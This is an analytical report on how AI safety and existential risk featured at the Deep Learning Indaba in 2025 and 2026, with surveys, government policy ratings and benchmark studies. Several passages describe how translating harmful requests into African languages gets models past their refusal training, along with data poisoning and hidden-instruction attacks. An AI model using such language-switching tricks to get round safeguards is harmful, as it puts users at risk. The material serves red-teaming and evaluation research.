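When TrustAI returned in 2025, its organisers shifted their focus from models to the public. They gave a full day to "Building Public Awareness and Engagement" and asked how AI could reflect the continent's varied values. In 2026 they considered the narrower, more technical question of whether researchers can trust one language model to grade another's answers. Researchers use these automated judges because they are far cheaper than human graders, and African researchers, who often have little money, are among the most likely to rely on them. The organisers warned that developers train most leading models largely on Western data, so an automated judge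 may mark down answers that are good in an African setting. They also feared that automated grading would take work from African data workers.

The TrustAI descriptions do not mention severe or existential risk, but the 2026 question is important to anyone who tests for such risks. A team that collects ten thousand answers in Hausa cannot easily read them all and will probably use a model to flag the dangerous ones. If that model cannot tell dangerous answers in Hausa from harmless ones, the team cannot rely on the test results.

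### Workshops and a panel in Kigali

The 2025 Indaba had 12 workshops, six full-day and six half-day. They covered subjects including climate, health, robotics, finance, African languages, data, quantum computing and neuroscience (Deep Learning Indaba, 2025). No workshop title mentioned AI safety. A workshop on computing was to cover "safe computing", by which its organisers meant cybersecurity.

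The closest thing to a policy debate was a symposium called "Responsible AI: from Africa to the World". The event page, IJCAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), names eight panellists, including Benjamin Rosman; Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI in Sweden; the head of Google Research Africa; and the editor-in-chief of *Nature*. IJCAI, an international AI conference, supported the symposium along with Microsoft, IBM and the United Nations University. According to the Deep Learning Indaba, Jane Munga of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank on international affairs, also spoke at the 2025 Indaba.

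The symposium's organisers started from the claim that Africa's grassroots researchers already lead the world in research with practical impact. They asked what the international community could learn from these researchers, not how Africa should respond to Northern ideas about responsible AI. They also complained that journals and conferences do not suit the conditions in which Africans do research. Rosman had signed the extinction statement two years earlier, but the programme did not mention this, and none of the advertised questions invited him to discuss it.

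### Counting the 2026 sessions

Deep Learning Indaba (2026) received 67 proposals for workshops and other sessions at its 2026 meeting in Lagos and accepted 22. The July announcement had 22 entries but only 20 distinct titles, because "How Do We Know AI Works?" and a session on plans for a pan-African research infrastructure each appeared twice.

The full timetable in Deep Learning Indaba's *Programme Details* (2026) lists the same 20 sessions and two more that account for the difference, one on AI in digital public infrastructure and one on supply chains. Deep Learning Indaba's *Accepted Workshops & Short Sessions* (2026) also lists the infrastructure session as accepted. The supply-chain session is harder to classify because the organisers printed the description of an intellectual property session under its title.

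The table below sorts the sessions by title, and by description where the title is unclear. Each session goes into the first group that fits, in this order:

- Explicit AI safety: the title uses the phrase "AI safety".
- Trust and evaluation: the session is mainly about whether AI systems work or deserve trust.
- Sovereignty and data: the session is mainly about who makes, owns or controls African data, language resources, infrastructure or models, or about what makes AI African.
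- Applications: the session is mainly about a use of AI, such as health or climate.
- Other: everything else, including neuroscience and quantum computing.

| Group | Distinct titles in July | Sessions in the timetable | Scheduled hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit AI safety | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Trust and evaluation | 3 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Sovereignty and data | 7 | 8 | 16.5 |
| Applications | 5 | 6 | 14.5 |
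| Other | 4 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Total | 20 | 22 | 49 |

One of the 22 sessions mentioned AI safety, and it took up about 6% of the hours. No title included the word "extinction" or "superintelligence", and neither did the description of any other event that week.

Some of the sorting is debatable. Counting the workshop on African values as "other" would put applications ahead of sovereignty and data in total hours, though not in number of sessions. Explicit AI safety would rank last under any reasonable sorting.

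The result depends much more on what "safety" means. Samuel Segun and other advocates of a wide definition would count all three sessions on trust and evaluation. At "How Do We Know AI Works?", for example, health researchers examined how little evidence there is that AI tools for clinicians are effective and safe. Those advocates would probably also count two sessions from other groups. One was about building AI agents without depending on frontier models, and its organisers listed "AI safety and policy" among four tensions to discuss. The other used the war in northern Ethiopia to examine how disinformation and hate speech on social media can contribute to violence. By that definition, six sessions covered safety and took up 13 hours, about a quarter of the workshop time.

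The session on Ethiopia was about mass violence, which is what Ireri and colleagues had in mind when they defined severe risk. Its organisers presented it as a workshop on peacebuilding, so a reader going by the title could miss the connection.

### Red-teaming in Lagos

The only session with "AI safety" in its title was a three-hour introduction to red-teaming, which its organisers defined as systematic, adversarial probing for "harmful or misaligned behaviour". They proposed to show researchers how to adapt the method to African languages and uses. Their stated reason was that companies and governments are introducing AI in Africa faster than anyone is developing the tools to check it.

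Three of the four listed speakers, Jonathan Shock, Joanna Wiaterek and Sumaya Nur Adan, had already written about severe risk. The fourth was Annette Hübschle.

The workshop also fits with work at Shock's university, the University of Cape Town, whose *Research & Innovation Focus* lists red-teaming frameworks for AI systems trained in Africa and an African Compute Initiative that would give safety researchers more processing power. According to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action*, Shock announced the initiative, a way for universities to share computers, at a round table on safe and trusted AI. The panel recommended that anyone buying AI for critical infrastructure set safety benchmarks and keep a non-AI alternative.

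This is selective adoption. The speakers took a method that frontier companies use and offered it to people who might apply it to a Swahili health assistant. The word "misaligned" links the description to the narrow agenda, but the description does not mention pathogens or loss of control. A participant could have used everything in it without believing that either is likely.

In 2023, a student society introduced AI safety at a national event. The subject's standing had risen by 2026, when a professor and three colleagues won a workshop at the main Indaba, where two-thirds of proposals were rejected. Their workshop ran at the same time as sessions on African languages, health, climate and neuroscience, so a speech researcher interested in red-teaming had to miss the first half of the Masakhane workshop to attend.

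Attendees could learn some related skills elsewhere. On the first day, Manar Hamed taught a practical session on how attackers make AI systems fail, for instance by corrupting training data or hiding instructions in text that a language model will read. Blessing Ogbuokiri's tutorial on "responsible and sovereign AI" covered common fairness tests and ways to check fairness without demographic labels, which many African datasets lack.

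The papers chosen for oral presentation show what people had spent months on. None of the nine titles concerns severe risk, but at least three concern reliability. One is about false content in machine translation of African languages, another is about whether a popular method of explaining models still works on Nigerian text, and a third is about when a system that forecasts river flow should defer to a person. All three study systems with a defined task, the kind that Timnit Gebru wants researchers to build.

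### AGI at the booth, power on the main stage

The few events that mentioned AGI came from the industry trying to build it. Google Research advertised two half-hour question sessions at its exhibition booth, where Alex Goldin would present work by Google DeepMind's Post-AGI Research Team and ask attendees what the research priorities should be. The programme also had a one-hour breakfast session with an unnamed mentor who had worked on Google's Gemini models and now studied the risks and opportunities of AGI. The mentor wanted to hear what attendees thought AGI would mean for their communities.

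These were invitations to discuss the subject and offer African views on it, rather than presentations of a finished agenda. But they were small and optional, and took place before the day's sessions or during breaks.

The organisers gave a main-stage hour to Margaret Mitchell, a critic of the industry and co-author of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, for a talk titled "Who defines AI, and whose interests does it serve?" In her summary, she argued that a few actors with concentrated interests largely control how AI advances, and that they may put power and market position ahead of measurable benefits to people. Raesetje Sefala, a researcher at Gebru's institute DAIR, led the discussion afterwards. Many safety researchers also worry about a handful of companies racing for market position, so someone could agree with Mitchell and still fear extinction, but she did not draw that connection in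 her summary.

Rabothata (2026), a doctoral student who kept a diary of the meeting, called the keynote powerful, though she gave the speaker's first name as Melanie. She wrote that it encouraged the audience to ask whether rapid advances help society or mainly reinforce commercial interests. Her highlight that day was a conversation with David Adelani, whose tests of language models in African languages are directly relevant to her own research into mathematical reasoning in South African languages. One diary cannot represent the whole meeting, but hers suggests that a student may admire a speech about power and still attend mainly to meet a researcher whose papers she cites.

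### Sovereignty as the competing priority

Nigatu recalls that much of the conversation at the Lagos meeting was about sovereignty over knowledge, data, technology and infrastructure. She ran the workshop on African values on the last day with Birhane and Teanna Barrett, and went into it asking what African AI sovereignty means, how to achieve it and what threatens it.

Participants thought current efforts focus too much on data. They believed that sovereignty also requires control over computing power, cloud storage, research, policy and funding, and that local communities should receive direct economic benefits.

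The panellists disagreed about how to get there. Some pointed to China and India, which seemed to have thrown off the influence of their colonial past in technology, partly through heavy government investment. But the panellists warned against copying these countries blindly, because some of their projects had gone ahead with little regard for the serious harm they did to people and the environment. Others wanted to give African researchers time to grow more slowly, guided by their communities. Another suggestion was to encourage African businesses to invest, so that less of the money would come from the West.

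Workshop participants also discussed what counts as good data. Chris Emezue presented the African AI Atlas, a project that found 7.5 times more African data by looking beyond the usual online collections. Nigatu concludes that Western standards lead people to discard much of what Africans produce, including data collected with poor connections and unreliable power.

The recurring danger in Nigatu's account is dependence on outsiders who own the infrastructure, set the standards and take the profits. None of her four main points is about what a very capable model might do. This emphasis is not surprising in one organiser's reflection on a workshop about African values, but the rest of the programme supports her description of the wider meeting. In an invited talk, Kate Kallot, who runs the data company Amini, asked whether African communities must keep adapting to technology made elsewhere.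 The closing panel discussed what a credible path to African AI sovereignty would look like in 2035.

Sovereignty can also mean practical work with data. Idris Abdulmumin helped run two of the sessions on African language data. *Deep Learning Indaba 2026 Reflection* (Abdulmumin, 2026) describes a discussion of the archives held by Nigerian media organisations, including one in Kano that has more than 16 terabytes from five years. Abdulmumin taught participants to turn scanned documents and recordings into text, and a panel explained licences and consent. When he demonstrated a tool for labelling data, the audience asked for sign language support, which his team has since added. Few of the arguments about extinction give researchers a clear next step, as this work does and the red-teaming workshop tried to do.

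Sovereignty became prominent partly because of the organisers. In 2025 no workshop title used the word "sovereign", and "sovereignty" appeared once in the 12 descriptions. The organisers then gave the 2026 meeting the theme "Sovereign Intelligence: Africa's Path in a Frontier AI World". Deep Learning Indaba's *Call for Workshops & Short Sessions* (2026) listed fit with the theme, direct or indirect, as a criterion for reviewing proposals. The African languages workshop, called "Voices of Africa" in 2025, became "Cultivating Sovereign African NLP" (natural language processing), but the work changed more slowly than the vocabulary.

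Companies also use the word. Cassava, which sells computing services, sponsored a session on "sovereign compute", and a tutorial gave each participant $5 of credit to try an African-hosted cloud service. Critics should examine the commercial motives behind both this concern and warnings of extinction, though such motives do not make either concern fake.

AI sovereignty competes with safety for attention, but it could also create a need for safety work. Companies that sell frontier models usually test them first, even if the tests cover African languages poorly. If researchers in Lagos build their own AI agents, they can't rely on a company in California to test them. People at the session on agents without frontier models would have to do their own testing, and they could start with the skills taught at the red-teaming workshop.

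### Why severe risk was missing

Community members wrote the proposals for the 2026 sessions, but reviewers turned down 45 of the 67. The organisers were therefore only partly right to describe the sessions as a snapshot of what the community is thinking about, with every theme coming directly from its members. The Indaba has not published the subjects of the rejected proposals, so it is unclear whether the one accepted safety proposal was the only one submitted or one of ten.

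The selection rules could have worked for or against a safety session. Reviewers treated originality as one of the most important criteria, which would have helped a subject with little history at the Indaba. They also considered whether the organisers had run similar sessions before, and whether the organisers and speakers had real ties to the community, which would have hurt newcomers. Sefala, a colleague of Gebru's, was one of two people applicants could contact about the call, and so had at least some part in the process that accepted the red-teaming workshop. That counts against the idea that critics of the safety agenda kept it out of the Indaba, although the reviewers' names are not public.

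People may also stay away from a conference because they assume it isn't for them. In the call, the organisers invited applications from AI surveillance researchers who had "previously felt that the Indaba was not a space" for such work. They did not single out safety researchers in this way, but some safety researchers may have felt the same.

A shortage of specialists would produce the same gap. Three of the four red-teaming speakers also write papers and policy briefs on severe risk, and such a small group may not be able to staff a second workshop. Sessions had to take place in person, and acceptance did not guarantee money for travel or accommodation. A climate group with members in a dozen countries can meet these conditions more easily than two independent researchers in Nairobi.

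Sponsors might influence a programme without ever asking for a change. In Deep Learning Indaba's *DLI Impact Report 2025* (2026), the organisers asked their supporters for one thing, introductions to others who could provide long-term funding. Organisers who need such funding have a reason not to offend donors. Google's list of its involvement in the 2026 meeting includes Indaba trustees, the awards chair and the sponsorship chair. Yet the organisers gave the main stage to Mitchell, who spoke about the concentrated power of companies like the ones paying for the event. It is also unclear whether Google would want more or less discussion of extinction risk, since Google DeepMind's chief executive signed the 2023 statement and its staff brought the subject of AGI to Lagos.

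Conversations outside the sessions leave few records. Vukosi Marivate wrote that people in Lagos discussed safety, which the titles alone barely suggest. Rabothata and Abdulmumin both described dinners and chance meetings where people talked about African languages, but both of them study those languages. The organisers could easily settle part of the question by publishing the titles of the 45 rejected proposals, with the applicants' permission.

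## Surveys, interviews and coded documents

Even a full list of proposals would not show the views of researchers who submitted none. Nobody appears to have published a poll or interview study that asks African machine learning researchers about AI safety or existential risk, so any claim that most of them fear extinction, or that most of them dismiss it, is a guess.

None of the available surveys adequately measures how African machine learning researchers view Northern AI safety and existential-risk agendas. Surveys of Africans who work with AI have covered other subjects, and surveys with questions about extinction have included hardly anyone in Africa.

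### Africans who work with AI

The survey closest to this topic is *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange, 2025). Its 157 respondents had grown up in 25 African countries and worked with AI or studied it. About 40% were researchers and 22% were data scientists. Most had links to one of two 2023 workshops, in Namibia and Ghana. The Ghana workshop has the same name and year as the Trustworthy AI workshop at the 2023 Indaba, so some respondents had probably attended the Indaba.

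The questions were about trust, and none mentioned extinction or frontier models. Of the 157 respondents, 119 agreed that AI would greatly benefit everyone in society. Respondents were more willing to trust AI with weather emergencies or translation than with loans, hiring or identifying criminals.

Only one question in the survey by Amugongo and colleagues came close to AI safety. It asked whether it matters more that AI systems are "safe and secure" or that someone can be held to account when they fail. They report that respondents strongly favoured accountability. But the statement in the printed questionnaire puts safety above accountability, so agreeing with it meant choosing safety. It is therefore unclear which one respondents favoured.

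Respondents also explained in their own words what trust meant to them. They used "reliable" or "reliability" 34 times and "fair" or "fairness" four times, and nobody mentioned bias. The question was about trust in general, and someone describing trust in a friend has no reason to bring up biased data. The answers are therefore only weak evidence that respondents have not adopted the vocabulary of Northern AI ethicists, who write a great deal about bias.

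Of the 111 respondents who worked in Africa, 76 said they would trust AI used by their doctor or a national hospital, compared with 16 of the 46 who worked elsewhere. The two groups came from the same countries and had similar jobs. Amugongo and colleagues suggest that Africans abroad may be less trusting because they know more about racial discrimination in medicine. Members of the diaspora wrote much of the published criticism of the safety agenda, so this difference is a reason not to assume that colleagues in Kampala or Accra agree with them.

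### AI researchers worldwide

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. Grace and colleagues tried to avoid attracting only such people. They offered $50, kept the invitation vague, and found that only about 10% of respondents had thought "a great deal"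 about the social impact of machines smarter than humans. These precautions don't address Dietterich's complaint, which was about the questions rather than who took part.

The answers are also out of date. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, which was 13 years earlier than the forecast from a similar survey the year before. They expected AI to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics about 20 years after it wrote a bestselling novel, but it has already solved such problems. Since views moved that far in one year, they may be very different now.

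For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers an open question in the summer of 2024: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who answered, 3.4% named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

The 3.4% figure for existential risk depends on how the team sorted the answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam says they were sorted by hand and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. Alignment and control came up in 4.0% of answers, advanced AI in 2.0%, safety in general in 1.6%, and people losing power to machines in 1.0%. Together with existential risk, these categories cover at most 12% of answers, since one answer could be counted in up to three categories.

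Low percentages are normal here because respondents could name any concern. Only 4.5% named bias, the central subject of much AI ethics, as their main worry. The similarly low figure for extinction is therefore poor evidence that researchers don't care about it.

The findings of the two surveys don't necessarily conflict. Grace and colleagues asked whether the danger of extinction is real, while O'Donovan and colleagues asked which danger matters most. A researcher could give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is happening already. A poll at the Indaba would need both questions, and a third on who should make decisions about frontier models.

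Researchers outside Africa share the resentment of corporate power over research that is common at the Indaba. Most of O'Donovan and colleagues' survey respondents thought the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. About a third of the respondents who gave a country worked in the United States or Britain. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, also lists concern about who sets research agendas among its main findings.

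### How few respondents were in Africa

Grace and colleagues compared 1,609 respondents by where they took their first degree. Of these, 624 had studied in Asia, 499 in Europe and 414 in North America. They combined Africa with the rest of the world in a group of 72.

O'Donovan and colleagues ran a broader survey. They invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, 714 of them from people working in 47 low- and middle-income countries. China and India accounted for 60% of the 714, which leaves about 286 people in the other 45 countries. The number in Africa can't be much higher than that and is probably much lower, because these countries are spread over several continents.

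*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Of the 211 experts who gave a region, 167 were in North America or Europe and two were in Africa.

Even a larger group would not reveal much. Suppose an international survey had 30 respondents in Africa, and half of them called extinction a global priority. For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is

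1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of people who gave the answer and n is the number of people. Here p is 0.5 and n is 30, so the square root is about 0.091. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.179, or about 18 percentage points. The true share could be anywhere from 32% to 68%, so the survey could not distinguish a one-third minority from a two-thirds majority.

Rare answers are even harder to detect. If African researchers named existential risk as often as O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents did, a sample of 30 would include one who did so on average. About a third of such samples would include none, and a careless reader might conclude from one of these that nobody in Africa worries about extinction.

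The Indaba could easily do much better. A random sample of 277 of the 988 people who attended in Kigali would have had a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. This margin covers only sampling error and assumes that everyone in the sample replies. O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 7.6% and offered their survey only in English. If people who ignore a survey think differently from those who answer it, adding more respondents of the same kind does not remove the bias.

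### Whether knowledge brings worry

African researchers might be less worried about severe risk than safety specialists because they have considered and rejected the arguments, or because they have had little reason to consider them. Surveys elsewhere give some support to the second explanation. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI experts knew little about basic ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least concerned about catastrophe. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher odds of extremely bad outcomes.

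People who are already worried may be more likely to read about safety, so neither result shows that learning about it makes people worry. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to question the same people before and after a course. The organisers of a session like the red-teaming workshop in Lagos could do this with a short form.

General expertise in AI has a less consistent effect. Only 9% of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an earlier survey. In Africa, experts seem to be more cautious than the public. In the *Nteasee* study of AI in health care, the public was mostly optimistic, while the experts were both optimistic and cautious. Amugongo and colleagues also found that people with higher qualifications were more likely to see reasons to fear AI. These studies covered health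 care or AI in general, so they do not show that African experts are more worried about extinction.

Public opinion also can't show what researchers think. According to IT-Online, 62% of Tanzanians and 57% of Kenyans and Ugandans in a 2021 poll, taken before ChatGPT existed, expected AI mostly to harm people in their country. Stuff described a 2026 survey of young people in ten African and South Asian countries, including these three, in which two-thirds of respondents said they used AI every day. People can use AI daily and still distrust it, but any views they had of AI in 2021 were about quite different technology.

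### Whether extinction stories distract people

Gebru, Okolo and other critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. The researchers showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then measured their concerns.

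Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which suggests that people do not divide a fixed amount of worry among the problems of AI.

The result is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, that readers who hear about extinction stop caring about bias. But the participants came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research programme in Zurich. Kenyans are unlikely to react in the opposite way, but nobody has checked. The participants also read only a few headlines, which is different from following years of news coverage.

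The experiments barely address the argument about money and power, because Hoes and Gilardi measured concern rather than spending or policy. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes qualified her conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

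To test whether warnings about extinction affect funding, researchers could show one to half of a group of grant reviewers, then ask all of them to divide a fixed sum between, say, a Luganda speech dataset and a test of frontier models. If the warned reviewers gave less to the dataset than the others did, that would support the critics' claim that such warnings draw money away from this kind of work, for which they now lack evidence.

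### What African governments say

Governments are easier to study than researchers because they publish their positions. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read two sets of documents. One contained 35 speeches, press releases and statements from 2023 to 2026 by ten African governments and the African Union. The other contained national AI strategies and policy frameworks from thirteen countries, along with the African Union's.

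Each strategy was rated on four things: its general tone, how strongly it presented AI as a means of development, how much attention it gave to safety, and how detailed its plans were. The speeches were sorted into three groups. "Development Champions" talk mainly about growth, "Governance Advocates" stress regulation and ethics, and "Strategic Balancers" do some of both.

Every strategy put a high emphasis on development, but attention to safety ranged from high in Nigeria and Morocco to low in Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania. Where governments discussed risks, they concentrated on what Iluobe and Selvan call "proximate" safety, which includes disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybercrime and job losses. They said little about "structural" safety, which covers the concentration of power in a few companies or states, weaker democratic oversight, and advanced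 systems that pursue goals of their own.

Nine countries and the African Union appear in both sets of documents, so what governments write can be compared with what they say in public.

| Government | Attention to safety in strategy | Attention to safety in speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high |
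| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Zambia | Low | Low |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |

Four governments gave safety less attention in speeches than in their strategies, and only South Africa gave it more. The gap is widest in Ethiopia, whose prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026 that "our slumber" worried him more than AI. This may be because officials have to cover risk when they write a strategy, but politicians can leave it out of a launch speech.

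Iluobe and Selvan offer a practical explanation for the focus on near-term harms. Disinformation and privacy violations have identifiable victims, sometimes including politicians themselves, and existing regulators know roughly what to do about them, but ministries of communications have no obvious procedure for dealing with the concentration of AI power in California. Iluobe and Selvan also see some merit in the idea that safety is a luxury for countries that lack hospitals and electricity, but they consider it incomplete, partly because surveillance and disinformation are already harming Africans.

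Iluobe and Selvan count dependence on foreign technology as a structural risk and say governments pay it little attention, although Kenya's strategy discusses data colonialism and the power of platforms. Dependence was one of the main subjects when researchers met in Lagos for the 2026 Indaba. By Iluobe and Selvan's definition, people there who debated the ownership of cloud storage and computing power were discussing structural safety, though the programme called it sovereignty. Neither the governments nor the researchers paid much attention to misaligned AI.

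The ratings are imprecise. They are based on thirty-five statements from eleven bodies, about three each, so one unusual speech could change a government's rating. Iluobe and Selvan do not report whether they each rated the documents independently and compared results, as Birhane and colleagues did with most of the conference papers they studied. A "high" rating for safety also covers ethics and governance in general. Nigeria's rating rests partly on a formal framework for assessing risk, which need not concern frontier AI.

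Iluobe and Selvan want governments to pay more attention to safety, and they thank Chinasa Okolo, Jonathan Shock and people at an effective altruism conference for their help. They left out some documents because of language, and they warn that strategies often promise more than governments can carry out. Most African states have no AI strategy, so the thirteen countries are among the most engaged. The study improves on Segun and colleagues' figure of 26.8% because it is more recent and grades how much attention governments gave safety, while the earlier figure reflects only whether a country showed any activity on it.

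Public statements may not reflect what officials believe. Iluobe and Selvan chose speeches and statements mainly about AI, which governments often make to attract investment. A minister who privately feared that people could lose control of advanced AI would have little reason to say so while opening a data centre.

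## Technical studies of model safety in African languages and settings

Researchers' choice of studies also reveals their priorities. In 2026, several teams that include people with ties to the Indaba published tests of whether AI models behave safely in African languages. Like the red-teaming workshop in Lagos, they took their methods from Northern safety research and applied them mostly to present harms such as hate speech and bad medical advice. They call this work "safety" more often than "ethics", although many of them specialize in language technology.

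### Why refusals weaken outside English

Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. They first train it to predict text from an enormous collection, mostly in English, with a little Hausa or Zulu from which the model gains some ability in those languages. They then train it to refuse harmful requests, again using mostly English examples and ratings. The refusal training may not carry over to Zulu, so a model that can process the language well enough to answer a dangerous question may do so, even if it would refuse the same question in English.

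*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) found that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 53% of a set of dangerous requests in Zulu, compared with 1% in English. The model refused 17% of the Zulu requests and gave unclear answers to the rest. Results in Scots Gaelic were similar, which suggests that the cause was a shortage of training text rather than anything particular to Africa. The three researchers worked in the United States, and GPT-4 is now several generations old, but African teams still cite the result as a reason to run their own tests.

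In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies of the problem. Most of the team work at African institutions, and one of them, Idris Abdulmumin, helped run sessions at the 2026 Indaba. They blame both the uneven training text and a shortage of examples showing which answers native speakers prefer. They also found fewer safety tests for African languages than for languages of other regions.

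Some of the reported failures occur without an attacker. In one study, an OpenAI model told Hausa users that toxic local products were safe for people. In another, further training a model on harmless text in a new language weakened its safeguards. The second result matters to many people at the Indaba because a group adapting an open model to Luganda could accidentally make it less safe.

### Rules for African cases

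Translated English tests can miss harms that depend on local circumstances. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) therefore started from questions that 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries had written for a Google project. One question was about young Nigerian smokers who believe their age protects them from the health risks.

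For each question, the team had GPT-5 write five to eight rules for how a chatbot should respond in that country. Other models wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. Google Translate then put the rules and conversations into ten African languages, including Akan, Luganda and Zulu.

The team asked 15 models to decide whether each conversation broke the rules. Eight were guard models, which developers use to screen the inputs and outputs of other AI systems. The team reported F1 scores out of 100, which are high only if a model catches most violations and raises few false alarms. DeepSeek-3.1, the best model in the African languages, scored 98 in English and 81 when both the rules and the conversation were in an African language. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, fell from 50 to 38, and NVIDIA's NeMoGuard fell from 37 to 1. Only PolyGuard scored higher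 in the African languages than in English, but the difference was slight and its English score was poor.

Bad translation may explain part of the drop. Native speakers checked translations in only four languages, with one person reading 20 samples in each. The team used their judgements to set a cut-off for an automatic quality score, then applied the same cut-off to the other languages. The team left out Tumbuka, a language spoken in Malawi, because its translations scored close to zero.

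Abdullahi and colleagues call their subject AI safety, but their test covers present harms such as misinformation, stereotypes and hate speech. They want regions to have "a measure of sovereignty" in deciding what behaviour is acceptable, which is close to what people argued for in Lagos. Their own test provides only part of that control, because African experts chose the problems but an American company's model generated the rules for solving them.

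### When a bad answer looks like a refusal

A model that gives few harmful answers in Igbo may be cautious, or it may not understand Igbo. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models with harmful requests in English and seven African languages. It separated these possibilities by sorting the answers into harmful help, explicit refusals and "deflections", which are off-target answers that neither help nor refuse. David Adelani, a co-author, was at the 2026 Indaba.

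The table gives the percentage of answers in each group. The African figures are averages that leave out isiXhosa, for which some results were missing.

| Model | Harmful: English | Harmful: African | Refused: English | Refused: African | Deflected: English | Deflected: African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9 | 38.1 | 56.3 | 17.8 | 3.8 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 90.7 | 83.1 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
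| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 | 32.6 | 81.0 | 43.4 | 5.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9 | 7.5 | 80.7 | 79.9 | 8.4 | 12.6 |
| Average of all 16 | 15.8 | 17.2 | 78.1 | 62.7 | 6.1 | 20.1 |

On average, refusals fell by 15 percentage points, but harmful answers rose by little more than one point because most of the lost refusals became deflections. This result is less alarming than the one for GPT-4 in Zulu, but the models' confusion offers little protection because it disappears as they learn the language. Grok-4.3 deflected fewer Amharic requests about African situations than Grok-3 did, and gave harmful answers to more of them (18% against 13%). In most other comparisons, the newer model in a family was both safer and better at the language.

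The setting of a request mattered as well as its language. When the team adapted standard requests to African places and institutions, GPT-5.2's rate of harmful answers rose from 2.6% to 10.9% across all eight languages, and from 1% to 7% in English. The adapted requests were not exact equivalents, so some may have been harder to recognise as harmful. Still, a company could find part of the problem without translators, by testing African cases in English.

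GPT-4.1 sorted the answers. Native speakers who labelled a sample agreed with it on 80% of the Swahili answers but only 57% of the Amharic ones. With that much disagreement, the small average rise in harmful answers means very little.

Akinode and colleagues present their work as safety research. Their categories include physical harm and hacking, which could become severe, as well as fraud, harassment and exam cheating, which usually would not.

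### A safety test from the Masakhane network

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) is the study with the strongest links to the Indaba. Thirteen of its 23 authors belong to Masakhane, the language network that began as an Indaba workshop. One author, Jonas Kgomo, was on the programme of the 2023 safety workshop at IndabaX South Africa. Another, Samuel Segun, is the leading advocate of a wide definition of AI safety.

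The team drew up ten categories of harm from an existing English benchmark, the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, Segun's proposals for Africa, and meetings with two experts on African AI ethics and governance. These categories partly address the complaint that a wide definition gives engineers nothing to test. The team then created about 2,000 requests in each of ten languages, including Oromo, Shona, Twi and Wolof. Each scenario had two harmless requests and two harmful ones, so a model could not do well just by reacting to a sensitive subject. In a scenario about ethnic tension before an election, for example, a harmless request might be for advice on calming a dispute, and a harmful one might be for insults to post online.

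Grok 3 generated the scenarios and requests in English, because other models lacked up-to-date information about the countries or had safeguards that blocked sensitive content needed for the research. Three native speakers of each language checked the scenarios and labelled the requests.

Models were much better at recognising that a request was harmful than at naming the kind of harm. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, an open model adapted to African languages, scored 90.6 on the first task, but no model reached 60 on the second. Systemic and ethical risks were among the categories models most often got wrong. Azime and colleagues take this as a reason to consult more people in Africa when defining harms. It may also mean that these two categories are vague, which would be a problem for the wide definition itself.

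The team also rated complete answers from ten models for safety and language quality. The scores below are out of 100.

| Model | Safety: English | Safety: African | Language: English | Language: African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 99.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 93.3 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 73.5 | 46.8 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 77.4 | 55.1 | 73.8 | 46.3 |
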